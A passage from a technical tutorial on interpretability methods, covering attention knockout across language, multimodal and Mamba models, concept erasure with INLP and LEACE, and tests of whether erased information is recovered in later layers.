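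Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive the relation first and the subject later.

Part of the drop comes from blocking the first position of the text, which lowers the probability whichever token is there. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. For the other words, the drop across layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. Renormalisation may be one cause. If a head normally puts much of its weight on the first position, masking that position shifts that weight to other tokens.

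For subjects of several tokens, they also left only one subject token visible to the last position of GPT-2. The prediction usually survived if this was the subject's final token. Otherwise it typically lost 50 to 100 percent of its probability. Feucht and colleagues later observed token erasure in Llama at the subject's final token, so a position can evidently lose readable information about the individual tokens and still hold the information the model needs about the whole name.

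The same study also zeroed whole module outputs at the subject's final token, for ten consecutive layers at a time. To measure what the hidden state still encoded, the researchers applied the model's output layer to it, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured what share of them appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing early MLPs in GPT-2 lowered this share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention modules lowered it by less than 30 percent. MLPs therefore seem to supply most of the associated facts. The result is weaker evidence about whether attention is needed to combine the subject's tokens, because attention outside the ten zeroed layers still worked.

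### Knockout in multimodal models and Mamba

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) applied knockout to the LLaVA models, which answer questions about images. The image patches come first in the sequence, then the question, then the answer. Their main experiments used a 40-layer model, a window of nine layers and six types of questions.

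Blocking the last position from attending to the image had little effect for most question types, whereas blocking it from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30 percent. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image had a much larger effect, lowering the probability by about 60 percent on average when the block covered the first few layers. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged about 21 percent for four of the six question types. Most of the first drop came from blocking attention to patches without the relevant objects, and most of the second came from blocking attention to patches that showed those objects. The image information thus goes first to the question tokens and from there to the answer. Testing only the direct link from the image to the last position would have suggested that the model hardly used the image.

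Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, extended the method to Mamba, a type of language model without softmax attention. Each Mamba layer keeps a running state, which it updates at every token. The effect of position $j$ on the output at position $i$ can still be written as a single number for each feature,

$$M_{i,j} = C_i \Big( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k \Big) B_j,$$

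where $B_j$ writes the input at $j$ into the state, the matrices $A_k$ control how much of it remains at each later step, and $C_i$ reads it out. Knockout sets $M_{i,j}$ to zero. There is no softmax, so the other entries stay the same, and the operation is closer to value zeroing than to masking.

On 672 prompts that all the compared models completed correctly, blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability most in the later-middle layers, in both Mamba and GPT-2. The Mamba models did not show GPT-2's strong dependence on the first position, which supports the idea that this dependence is related to softmax normalisation. When Endy and colleagues blocked information flow from the last token to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose, for reasons that remain unexplained, to nearly 1, however low it had been.

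Mamba's layers also contain a short convolution that mixes neighbouring positions. This knockout leaves the convolution in place, so information from the previous token can still get through.

### Indirect paths between positions

Blocking direct attention between two positions leaves indirect paths open. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these paths can mask the effect of a block. The study showed Qwen3-VL-8B a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model had to produce the letter at the colon. It had already identified the relevant panel at the word "star". Seven tokens separate "star" from the colon, including the question mark and the markers that open the model's turn.

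| Positions that cannot attend to the shape word | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| The colon | 99.7% |
| The tokens between the shape word and the colon | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |

Blocking the direct path lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and blocking the indirect paths lowered it by 9.4. Blocking both lowered it by almost 75 points, to about the level of picking a panel at random. As a control, Gandikota and colleagues blocked the same later positions from attending to the token just before the shape word, and 99.9 percent of the answers were unaffected. The large drop is therefore specific to the shape word.

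The letter itself also has two routes from the image. When the researchers stopped 32 image-reading heads at the colon from attending to the image, 88.2 percent of answers survived. When they instead stopped the tokens between the image and the colon from attending to the image, 96.4 percent survived. With both blocks, only 2.6 percent did. In both examples, each route was nearly sufficient by itself, so blocking them one at a time would have made both look unimportant.

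*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) therefore takes knocking out the direct path to measure what the direct read adds to the information arriving through other tokens. The study also blocked the intermediate tokens, but the results were less clean.

The number of indirect paths between two tokens depends on the distance between them. With a causal mask, no indirect path runs from position $t-1$ to position $t$, so masking the direct link in every layer stops all information about token $t-1$ from reaching position $t$. For the token at $t-2$, a researcher must also stop position $t-1$ from attending to it. In general, the source token must be masked from every later position, up to and including the probed one.

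### Choosing the layers

A block also has to cover the right layers. Blocking a single layer gives the most precise location, but the information may have arrived earlier and stayed in the residual stream, or it may arrive later. *VLA-Trace* (2026) therefore blocks a window of layers centred on the layer of interest. In GPT-2, blocking the relation words in one layer had no noticeable effect, but blocking them in a nine-layer window caused a large drop. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 21 layers and found that larger windows caused larger drops, though they acknowledge that a window doesn't block information that moved in earlier layers.

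A nine-layer window covers less than a fifth of the layers in the large GPT-2 but 37.5 percent of those in a 24-layer model. Endy and colleagues recommend smaller windows for smaller models, because wide windows make localization less precise and cause much more general damage.

Blocking attention across even a very wide window of layers can miss a route that carries information. Gandikota and colleagues also asked the model for lists of letters, where the comma after each letter has to reflect what came before. When they blocked the comma's attention to the last letter, the model repeated that letter in 67.8 percent of cases. But 96.9 percent of answers survived when the block covered only the first 25 of the 36 layers, and the same share survived when it covered only the last 16. In both cases, the comma could still receive the necessary information in the unblocked layers.

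Researchers can also block attention in every layer from some depth onwards and vary the starting point. In the list task, Gandikota and colleagues blocked all text after the image from attending to the panel that should come next. When the block began at the first layer, the model skipped to the following matching panel in 84.8 percent of cases. This fell to 72.2 percent when the block began at layer 20, 37.4 percent at layer 21, and 2.8 percent at layer 25. By layer 25, the choice of panel hardly depended on attending to it. Blocks that begin at the first layer and end at varying depths instead test whether the later layers can make up for what the earlier ones missed.

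*Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports both kinds of sweep for models that reproduce a passage from a few optimised input vectors. Blocking attention to these vectors in early layers badly damaged the reproduction. Attention weight on the vectors was highest in the late layers, but blocking it there had almost no effect. High attention weights are therefore a poor guide to which layers to block.

### Decomposing a run without intervening

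Some methods trace information through a normal run without changing anything. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat every position and layer as a node in a graph. Attention heads, MLPs and residual connections are the edges between nodes. Each node's vector $x$ is a sum of incoming vectors $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and the importance of each edge depends on how close its vector is to the total:

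$$p_j = \max\big(\lVert x\rVert_1 - \lVert x - y_j\rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the three-token example, the normal output is $(1.6, 2.6)$, with a norm of 4.2. The contribution of "po" is $(0, 2)$, which is 2.2 from this output, so $p = 2.0$. For "the" and "or", $p$ is 0.4 and 1.8. Without the residual connection, "po" gets 48 percent of the importance, "or" 43 percent and "the" 10 percent.

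The algorithm starts at the prediction and works backwards, keeping only edges whose importance exceeds a chosen threshold. For a batch of 50 examples it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. It works on ordinary text and doesn't need specially paired prompts. In Llama 2 7B, Ferrando and Voita found that heads attending to the previous token and heads that merge the pieces of split words were important across many kinds of text.

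Because this procedure takes the attention weights as given, it credits the position whose value a head read, but not the tokens that made the head attend there. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also keeps the weights fixed, but divides the credit among the components that produced the query, key and value. The paper compares a related score, which measures how strongly one component feeds others, with the damage from removing that component's signal. Within each layer, the rank correlation averaged 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

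This agreement makes the scores useful for choosing what to ablate, but they measure something different from ablation. Chen and colleagues found that, on a task where the model must name the right person in a sentence, first-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. The components that earlier patching experiments had identified lost much of their credit when the task was absent. They conclude that attribution complements intervention but does not replace it.

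A decomposition describes how the parts of a vector add up in an undisturbed run. It can measure how much each of two routes contributes when both carry the same information, but not whether the model would still succeed without one of them. The blocking experiments on the shape word tested this in Qwen3-VL, which still answered correctly when either route was blocked alone but not when both were.

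## Erasing information and probing the layers that follow

Blocking attention stops new information from reaching a position, but the residual connection still carries what the position already holds into the next layer. To test that route, researchers erase the information from the hidden state, let the model continue from the altered state, and probe the layers that follow. These probes often recover the information. How to interpret this recovery depends on how much the erasure removed, and the usual methods remove only what a linear probe can use.

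### Iterative nullspace projection

The older of the two standard methods comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) begins with an ordinary linear classifier for the property to erase. For a property with two values, this classifier has one weight vector $w$ and responds only to the hidden state's component along $w$. The next step subtracts that component:

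$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The result lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors it maps to zero, so the classifier gives every input the same answer. A newly trained classifier may still predict the property, because several directions can each carry part of it. The researcher therefore trains another classifier on the projected states, projects out its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

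A two-dimensional example shows how INLP can erase other information along with the token. Let $z$ be $+1$ if the previous token was "po" and $-1$ if it was "err". Let $u$ be another feature of the text, which is $+1$ or $-1$ independently of the token, and suppose that the model stores the two as $(z+u,\; u)$. A classifier with weights $(1,-1)$ computes $(z+u)-u = z$, so it is always right. Projecting out its direction leaves $(u+\tfrac{z}{2},\; u+\tfrac{z}{2})$. Thresholding either coordinate at 1 still classifies three of the four possible states correctly, so INLP needs a second round. That round removes the direction $(1,1)$, which erases what remains of both $z$ and $u$.

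INLP removes too much here because the direction that best predicts the token differs from the direction in which the average hidden state moves. The average is $(-1,0)$ for "err" and $(1,0)$ for "po", so it moves along the first axis, while the classifier uses a diagonal to cancel out $u$. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed the difference between the averages in a single projection. On word embeddings, this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less.

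### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the hidden states and the labels. Equal averages are enough because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy or squared error, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average state. If all classes share the same average state, the predictor gives the same output at that state for every class, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor.

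Many edits meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant shift) that meets it while moving the hidden states as little as possible, in mean squared distance. To erase a single number $z$, it needs the average hidden state $\mu$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the hidden states, and a vector $\sigma$ that lists the covariance of each coordinate with $z$. The weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\sigma$ then give the best linear prediction of $z$, which is $w \cdot (x-\mu)$ apart from a constant. LEACE rescales this prediction, multiplies it by $\sigma$, the direction in which the state moves with $z$, and subtracts the result:

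$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x-\mu)}{w \cdot \sigma}\,\sigma$$

In the example, $\mu$ is zero, $\sigma = (1,0)$, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The prediction is $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and the denominator is 1, so LEACE subtracts $(z, 0)$ and leaves $(u, u)$. It removes the token completely and keeps $u$.

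| Method | What remains of $(z+u,\; u)$ | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(u+\tfrac{z}{2},\; u+\tfrac{z}{2})$ | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\; 0)$ | 3 |
| Removing the difference in averages | $(0,\; u)$ | 2 |
| LEACE | $(u,\; u)$ | 1 |

For a property with several classes, LEACE first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It then finds the subspace that varies with the labels, converts each state's component in that subspace back to the original scale, and subtracts it. Belrose and colleagues used this method to erase 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, which removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly predictable. The apparent result also depended on the method, since erasure damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer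 11 with LEACE.

Erasing a concept with k classes may require removing up to k − 1 dimensions. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 dimensions in its hidden state, so erasing token identity completely could wipe out the whole hidden state. Erasing the difference between a few chosen tokens is more practical.

Even a one-dimensional erasure can damage other information. *Hidden not Deleted* tests LEACE on small networks that store two features, A and B, in opposite directions on the same axis. LEACE reduced detection of B to chance, but it also more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. LEACE minimises the average change to the hidden state, but this does not protect a feature that shares an axis with the erased one.

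The guarantee applies to the loss, not to raw accuracy. If a coordinate is 0 after "err" and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability after "po", the two averages are equal and LEACE changes nothing, but a threshold at 0.5 still classifies three quarters of the cases correctly. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, so researchers need to check it on new data. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a particle-physics model, counts an erasure as complete only if a newly trained probe scores within 0.02 of chance on held-out data. It also compares the effect of each erasure with that of 999 matched erasers that target no real property.

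If a probe scores far below chance, the information is still there, because reversing the probe's answers makes it accurate. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained models to suppress what a probe could read, and some newly trained probes then got almost every label wrong. They recommend reporting the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher, and comparing it with the same score for shuffled labels.

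### Erasing at every layer

One way to deal with recovery is to erase the information again after every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. Fitting one eraser per layer on a normal run and then switching them all on can fail, because each erasure changes the hidden states that later erasers receive. Suppose that in a normal run "po" and "err" differ on average along $(1,0)$ after layer 2. With the token erased after layer 1, layer 2 might write the difference along $(0,1)$ instead. An eraser fitted to the normal run would remove differences along $(1,0)$ and leave this one in place.

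Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers in sequence. They fit the first eraser, apply it to all the data, run the next layer on the erased states, and fit the second eraser to that layer's output. They repeat this through the last layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because removing dozens or hundreds of dimensions at every layer reduces the model's output to gibberish.

The LEACE paper used its erasure method to scrub part-of-speech information from Llama and Pythia models, then measured how well the models still predicted text. For the smallest Llama model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, so it would have made the model look far more dependent on parts of speech. LEACE probably causes some unrelated damage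 too, because in three of the four Pythia models the loss after scrubbing was higher than if the model had guessed tokens by frequency alone. Losing grammatical information should not raise the loss that much.

Concept scrubbing tests whether a model can work without information about a property. It provides little evidence about where that information would have returned from, because each eraser removes the returning information before it can be measured. A recovery test instead erases the information once and does not modify the later layers.

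### Part of speech in BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from layer $i$ of BERT, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on each layer from $i+1$ to $n$. For part of speech, they used 12 coarse tags, the most common of which covers 31.8 percent of words.

They did this in two settings. In the first, BERT's input included the word at the probed position. After an erasure in one of the first seven layers, probes on the following layers fell only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points short of their normal accuracy. After an erasure in the later layers, they fell short by 16.6 to 46.4 points.

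In the second setting, a mask token replaced the word, so BERT had to infer its part of speech from the context. The information was harder to recover when it was erased in an early layer. After an erasure in layer 2, probes on the later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 percent accuracy, at best about ten points above always guessing the most common tag.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a visible word usually indicates its own part of speech. INLP removes the linear signal for "noun" or "verb", but much of the information about the word's identity may survive, and later layers can use it to work out the tag again. At a masked position, the word is hidden. The model could still infer the tag from the surrounding words, as it must have done originally, so the poor recovery is some evidence against the idea that attention can always replace what an erasure removes.

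The evidence is weak, however, because INLP removed different numbers of directions in different layers and settings, and Elazar and colleagues did not control for this. The number can be large. Erasing the 12 tags from BERT's final hidden states removed 264 directions with the words visible and 240 with them masked. Some of the failures to recover the erased information may therefore reflect general damage. They did control for damage when measuring the effect on word prediction at the final layer. With the words visible, removing the tags lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 89.7 percent.

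### Spatial extent in an astronomy model

Recovery is much faster and more complete in AION-1, a transformer that Polymathic AI trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) examined a version with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They trained a small network on the model's output to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates the galaxy's distance.

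$R^2$ measures the share of the variation that the predictions account for, with 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. Redshift predictions from nine numbers, mostly the galaxy's total brightness in different colours, scored 0.869. Adding an image of the galaxy, encoded as 576 tokens, raised the score to 0.931. Most of the gain arose in the first layer.

The image shows the galaxy's spatial extent, or how widely its light is spread. Zhang and colleagues measured extent by how much of the light falls outside the optical fibre that the telescope points at the galaxy. The model clearly uses extent, because $R^2$ for redshift fell to 0.556 when they replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness. The drop was largest for the most extended galaxies.

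They then used LEACE to erase extent from the output of layer 1 and trained new probes at each later stage. Each probe's input was the hidden state averaged over all 585 token positions.

| Probed property and stage | Normal run ($R^2$) | Extent erased after layer 1 ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Extent, output of layer 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| Extent, after the attention module of layer 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 |
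| Extent, end of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 |
| Redshift, end of the encoder | 0.918 | 0.865 |

A single attention module thus restored extent almost completely. As a control, Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of eraser to shuffled labels. It left the extent probe at 0.902 after layer 1 and the final redshift probe at 0.908. Erasing extent lowered the final redshift probe to 0.865, so most of that drop came from losing extent in particular. The restored extent information was therefore not a full substitute for what the eraser had removed.

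The MLP in layer 2 cannot have restored the information about extent, because the probe read the residual stream before that MLP ran. Attention might have restored it merely by weighting the positions unequally. Zhang and colleagues applied the eraser at every position but fitted it to the average over positions, and they point out that the guarantee covers only this average. If one position holds $+z$ after the erasure and another holds $-z$, the average is zero, so a probe on the average fails. A head that gives the two positions weights of 0.8 and 0.2 outputs $0.6z$, and the probe succeeds again.

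### The best-probing head and the necessary head

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the heads in layer 1 that carry the image information. A probe on Head 1's output predicted extent with an $R^2$ of 0.767, compared with 0.643 for the next best head. Head 1 also appeared to compute extent, because it attended mostly to the bright parts of the galaxy and the main direction of variation in its output followed the distance from the image centre.

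Yet zeroing Head 1 hardly changed the redshift prediction. Even among galaxies of similar extent, $R^2$ changed by less than 0.002. Zero is an unnatural value for the head's output, so they also swapped in its output for another galaxy at the same redshift but at the opposite end of the range of extent. The prediction moved less than 1 percent of the way to the other galaxy's prediction, whereas it would have moved all the way if the head alone had determined it.

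This is because the other heads also carry information about extent. A probe on the remaining eleven heads together predicted extent with an $R^2$ of 0.771, slightly better than a probe on Head 1 alone. The model uses extent but does not depend on any particular head's copy of it.

Dust within the galaxy, which dims and reddens its light, gave the opposite result. No head in layer 1 encoded the amount of dust well. The best, Head 3, reached an $R^2$ of only 0.264 with a linear probe and 0.397 with a non-linear one. But zeroing Head 3 lowered the redshift $R^2$ by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the layer changed it by at most 0.003. Among the dustiest fifth of galaxies, the redshift $R^2$ fell from 0.863 to 0.754, slightly below the 0.774 that the model reached without images. When Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the other eleven heads with their average outputs, Head 3 alone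 was enough to keep the overall $R^2$ at 0.928.

They could not find out what Head 3 computes. They tested whether it corrects colours for dust in the Milky Way, tracks a known feature of galaxy spectra, maps the galaxy's structure, or reconciles the image with the brightness measurements, but the data supported none of these hypotheses. A researcher who used probes to choose which head to ablate would have picked Head 1 and concluded that the image information hardly matters.

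### Slower recoveries in language models

Recovery can also take many layers. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the average hidden state of Phi-2, a language model with 32 layers. The direction of this average stays almost the same across ordinary prose and keeps most MLP neurons below the point at which they become active. Removing it at layer 10 increased the number of strongly active neurons about ninefold.

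Tuomi projected the direction out at layer 6 and followed the residual stream through the later layers. The cosine between the stream and the average direction was 0.16 below normal at layers 10 and 14, 0.10 below at layer 18, and back to normal by layers 26 to 30. Tuomi estimates that recovery takes about 12 to 16 layers, which matches the distance from layer 14, where the shortfall was still at its largest, to layers 26 to 30.

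The direction returns because nearly every attention module and MLP writes a small amount along it, whatever the text. Attention does this more steadily than the MLPs. Its output varies much less from token to token along this direction than in other directions, while the MLPs show no such difference. To stop the direction from returning, Tuomi removed it at all measured layers from the sixth on. This changed the next-token probabilities about eight times as much as removing it at layer 10 alone, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

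In this case, the model did not need to preserve any trace of what the projection removed, because each layer supplied the same reference again, partly from fixed bias parameters. Information about a particular token cannot return this way, because a constant is the same whichever token was there. But if an eraser happens to remove part of a shared direction like this one, later layers may partly repair the general damage, and probes may improve for that reason alone.

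Rupa and Andy found that later layers can partly recover erased information that differs between texts. They trained probes to tell whether Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, had memorised a passage. Their score is the probe's accuracy on passages it had not seen, minus the accuracy of a similar probe that only has to tell two paraphrases apart. Projecting out the probe's direction at layer 4 cut the score from 0.643 to 0.161, but the score had partly recovered by layer 6. The model still recited the passages almost as well as before, so it hardly used this direction for recitation.

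### Three explanations of recovery

In the earlier example, the word "poor" is split into "po" and "or". After layer 1, the position of "or" holds some information about "po". A researcher erases that information there, but a probe at the same position detects it again after layer 2. This could happen in at least three ways.

**A non-linear trace at the same position.** The erasure may have left information that an MLP can use but a linear probe cannot. Suppose the hidden state is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ after "po", and $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ after "err". The average hidden state is zero for both tokens, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But two MLP neurons can together compute $|x_1+x_2|$, which is 2 for "po" and 0 for "err", and a linear probe can then identify the token.

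Erasing information often leaves traces of it. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender associations from word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0 percent.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed a trace of this kind through later layers. They trained an image model to classify birds while LEACE removed information about the background (land or water) at layer 9. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original linear probe scored 0.44 at that layer, a refit linear probe scored 0.59, and a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, both linear probes could detect the background again. LEACE had made the average hidden states for land and water equal, but the hidden states still spread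 out in different directions for the two backgrounds, as in the "po" and "err" example.

This is the best direct evidence that a non-linear trace can survive an erasure and that linear probes can regain accuracy soon afterwards. However, the effect may be weaker in a model that has finished training. The image model was still learning while the eraser was active, and the background perfectly predicted the correct answer in its training data, so the model could lower its training loss by storing the background in a form that LEACE would miss.

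Even if the erased position keeps no trace of the information, a head in layer 2 can fetch it again from the position of "po", where the residual connection has preserved the embedding.

Whether a copy at another position can restore erased information depends on the model and on the information. With a causal mask, no copy elsewhere can restore the identity of "or" once it is erased at its own position. BERT and AION-1 let tokens attend in both directions, so even a token's own information may have spread to other positions and can be recovered from them.

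Erasing the information at every position does not fully block this route either. Elazar and colleagues did not apply the projection to BERT's special tokens, such as those marking the start and end of the text. LEACE also leaves non-linear traces at every position it treats, and a later layer could make such a trace readable at one position and pass it to another.

**Later layers may compute something new that correlates with the erased property.** In AION-1, for example, a later layer might compute the brightness of the galaxy's centre, which correlates with the galaxy's extent. A refit probe will use any such correlation. For tokens, the most obvious correlate is the surrounding text, as when a probe guesses "Har" from "vard". The bigram baseline helps in that case, but no comparable baseline exists for more complex properties.

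### Why erasure alone cannot choose among them

All three explanations predict that a probe will perform at chance right after the erasure and well above chance some layers later. More probing at the same position does little to distinguish them. If a non-linear probe succeeds right after the erasure, it shows that a trace of the information exists, but not that later layers use it. If the probe fails, a different non-linear probe might still have succeeded.

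If a frozen probe recovers along with the refit one, this suggests that the information has returned in its old form rather than in a new representation. Either an MLP that decodes a trace or a head that reads a copy could have restored it, since both could write in the old directions.

Zhang and colleagues probed halfway through a layer, which can rule out that layer's MLP as the source of any recovery. If the erased information reappears right after an attention module, the recovery could still have several causes. The head may have read the information from another position, or it may have attended to its own position and moved a surviving component into a direction the probe can use. Attention weights also depend on products of hidden states, so attention can respond to some non-linear traces of the information.

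A stronger eraser would help if it removed the traces without removing much else. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that brings even non-linear probes close to chance. But the property becomes hard to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions, so a model that fails to recover it may have also lost what it needed to do so. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can hide a property from every non-linear predictor and leave the rest intact.

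Erasing information at a position leaves every later component running, so the probe's score reflects everything those components restore together. To find out whether the restored information came from another position, the researcher also has to block attention to the other positions while the erasure is in place.

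## Combining erasure with blocked attention

A combined test compares four runs of one model on the same texts. The researcher leaves one run unchanged, blocks attention in another, erases the token information in a third, and does both in the fourth. If the erased information returns only when attention is not blocked, its recovery depends on attention to other positions. No published study appears to have done all four runs with the same probes, but several have done two or three of them.

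### The four runs and their arithmetic

Suppose a model reads words that end in the token "or" and begin with one of twenty tokens, "po" and "err" among them, all equally common. A probe at "or" has to name the first token. The current token is always the same and gives no clue, so guessing scores 0.05. The researcher erases the first token's identity from the hidden state at "or" after layer 4, with an eraser fitted on normal runs. The attention block covers layers 5 to 8 and masks every other position, in every head, for the position of "or" only. The probe reads the state after layer 8. These accuracies are invented:

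| | Attention open | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| First token erased | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Right after the erasure, the probe scores 0.05 in both erased runs, because the block has not begun yet. Accuracy then recovers to 0.80 with attention open, a gain of 0.75, and to 0.20 with attention blocked, a gain of 0.15. The difference between the gains, 0.60, is a first estimate of how much attention to other positions contributes to the recovery.

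Some of that difference may be a side effect of masking, which also changes the weights of the attention that remains. Blocking alone lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85. If it does the same harm after an erasure, it explains 0.05 of the 0.60 and leaves 0.55:

$$C = \big(D_{\text{erased}} - D_{\text{both}}\big) - \big(D_{\text{untouched}} - D_{\text{blocked}}\big) = 0.60 - 0.05 = 0.55$$

The score right after the erasure cancels out of this formula, but the researcher still needs it to check that the erasure worked. Grouping the terms the other way gives the same result. Erasure lowers the score by 0.10 with attention open and by 0.65 with attention blocked, a difference of 0.55. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. It measures how much more harm two interventions do together than the sum of their separate effects.

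$C$ can be small even when attention supplies nearly all the information, if most of it normally arrives after the layer where the erasure takes place. The accuracies below are also invented.

| What happens after layer 4 | Untouched | Blocked | Erased | Both | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention restores a lost copy | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Attention delivers most of the information for the first time | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
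| The position restores the information by itself | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Nothing restores it | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When attention delivers the information late, an erasure does little harm because there was little to erase. The probe then succeeds after the erasure because attention delivered the information as it normally does, which is evident from the low accuracy in the run with attention blocked. The four accuracies are therefore more informative than $C$ alone.

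The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If the four accuracies, in the order of the table, are 0.99, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80, then $C$ is 0.11. But the odds of a correct answer are 99, 19, 19 and 4 to 1, so blocking divides the odds by about five with or without an erasure, and there is almost no interaction on the odds scale. In the main example, blocking divides the odds by 1.6 without an erasure and by 16 with one, so the conclusion holds on either scale.

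### Why total information cannot rise

With the other positions masked, the later state at "or" depends on nothing but the erased state:

$$h_t^{(8)} = F\big(r(h_t^{(4)})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the eraser and $F$ stands for layers 5 to 8 with position $t$ attending only to itself. $F$ uses the same weights for every text and receives nothing from "po". The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that a computation cannot add information about something its input did not already carry. If $T$ is the first token, then

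$$I\big(T;\, h_t^{(8)}\big) \le I\big(T;\, r(h_t^{(4)})\big)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the token.

Linear decodability has no such limit. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, express it as V-information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid h)$$

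For linear probes, $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid h)$ is the lowest average loss they can reach with access to the hidden state $h$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest they can reach without it. V-information never exceeds mutual information, but it can grow from one layer to the next when an MLP transforms a non-linearly encoded trace into one that a linear probe can read.

It follows that any real recovery in the combined run is proof that the erased state still held information. Fano's inequality turns the probe's accuracy into a minimum number of bits. For twenty equally likely tokens and an error rate $p$,

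$$I \ge \log_2 20 - \big[H_2(p) + p \log_2 19\big]$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. At an accuracy of 0.05 the bound is zero. At 0.20 it is about 0.2 bits, so the erased state must have held at least that much of the 4.3 bits needed to identify the token, even though a linear probe found nothing there. The accuracy of 0.80 in the run with open attention requires at least 2.75 bits, but in that run the other positions could have supplied any share of them.

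The bound is a minimum, since the erased state may hold far more information than the later layers make readable. In *Hidden not Deleted*, a little noise destroyed the information that survived a suppression. Adding similar noise right after the erasure might show whether the recovery of 0.15 depends on equally fragile information.

A large $C$ also does not prove that the missing information was stored at another position. Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the token, and let $c$ be an unrelated feature, also $+1$ or $-1$, stored only at another position. Suppose the erased state keeps the product $zc$. LEACE, the linear eraser described earlier, does not remove this product, because the product averages zero for both tokens. If an attention head then copies $c$ from the other position, an MLP can compute $z$ from $zc$ and $c$. Blocking attention would prevent this recovery, even though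 the other position held no information about the token.

The argument holds if the researcher blocks attention by masking the scores. It does not quite hold if they zero the value vectors, because the remaining attention weights can still depend on the blocked token. If every text given to a causal model starts with the same marker, the researcher can leave that first position open. Its state is the same for every text, so it cannot reveal the token, and leaving it open avoids some of the damage that masking it causes.

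### Erasing one position or all of them

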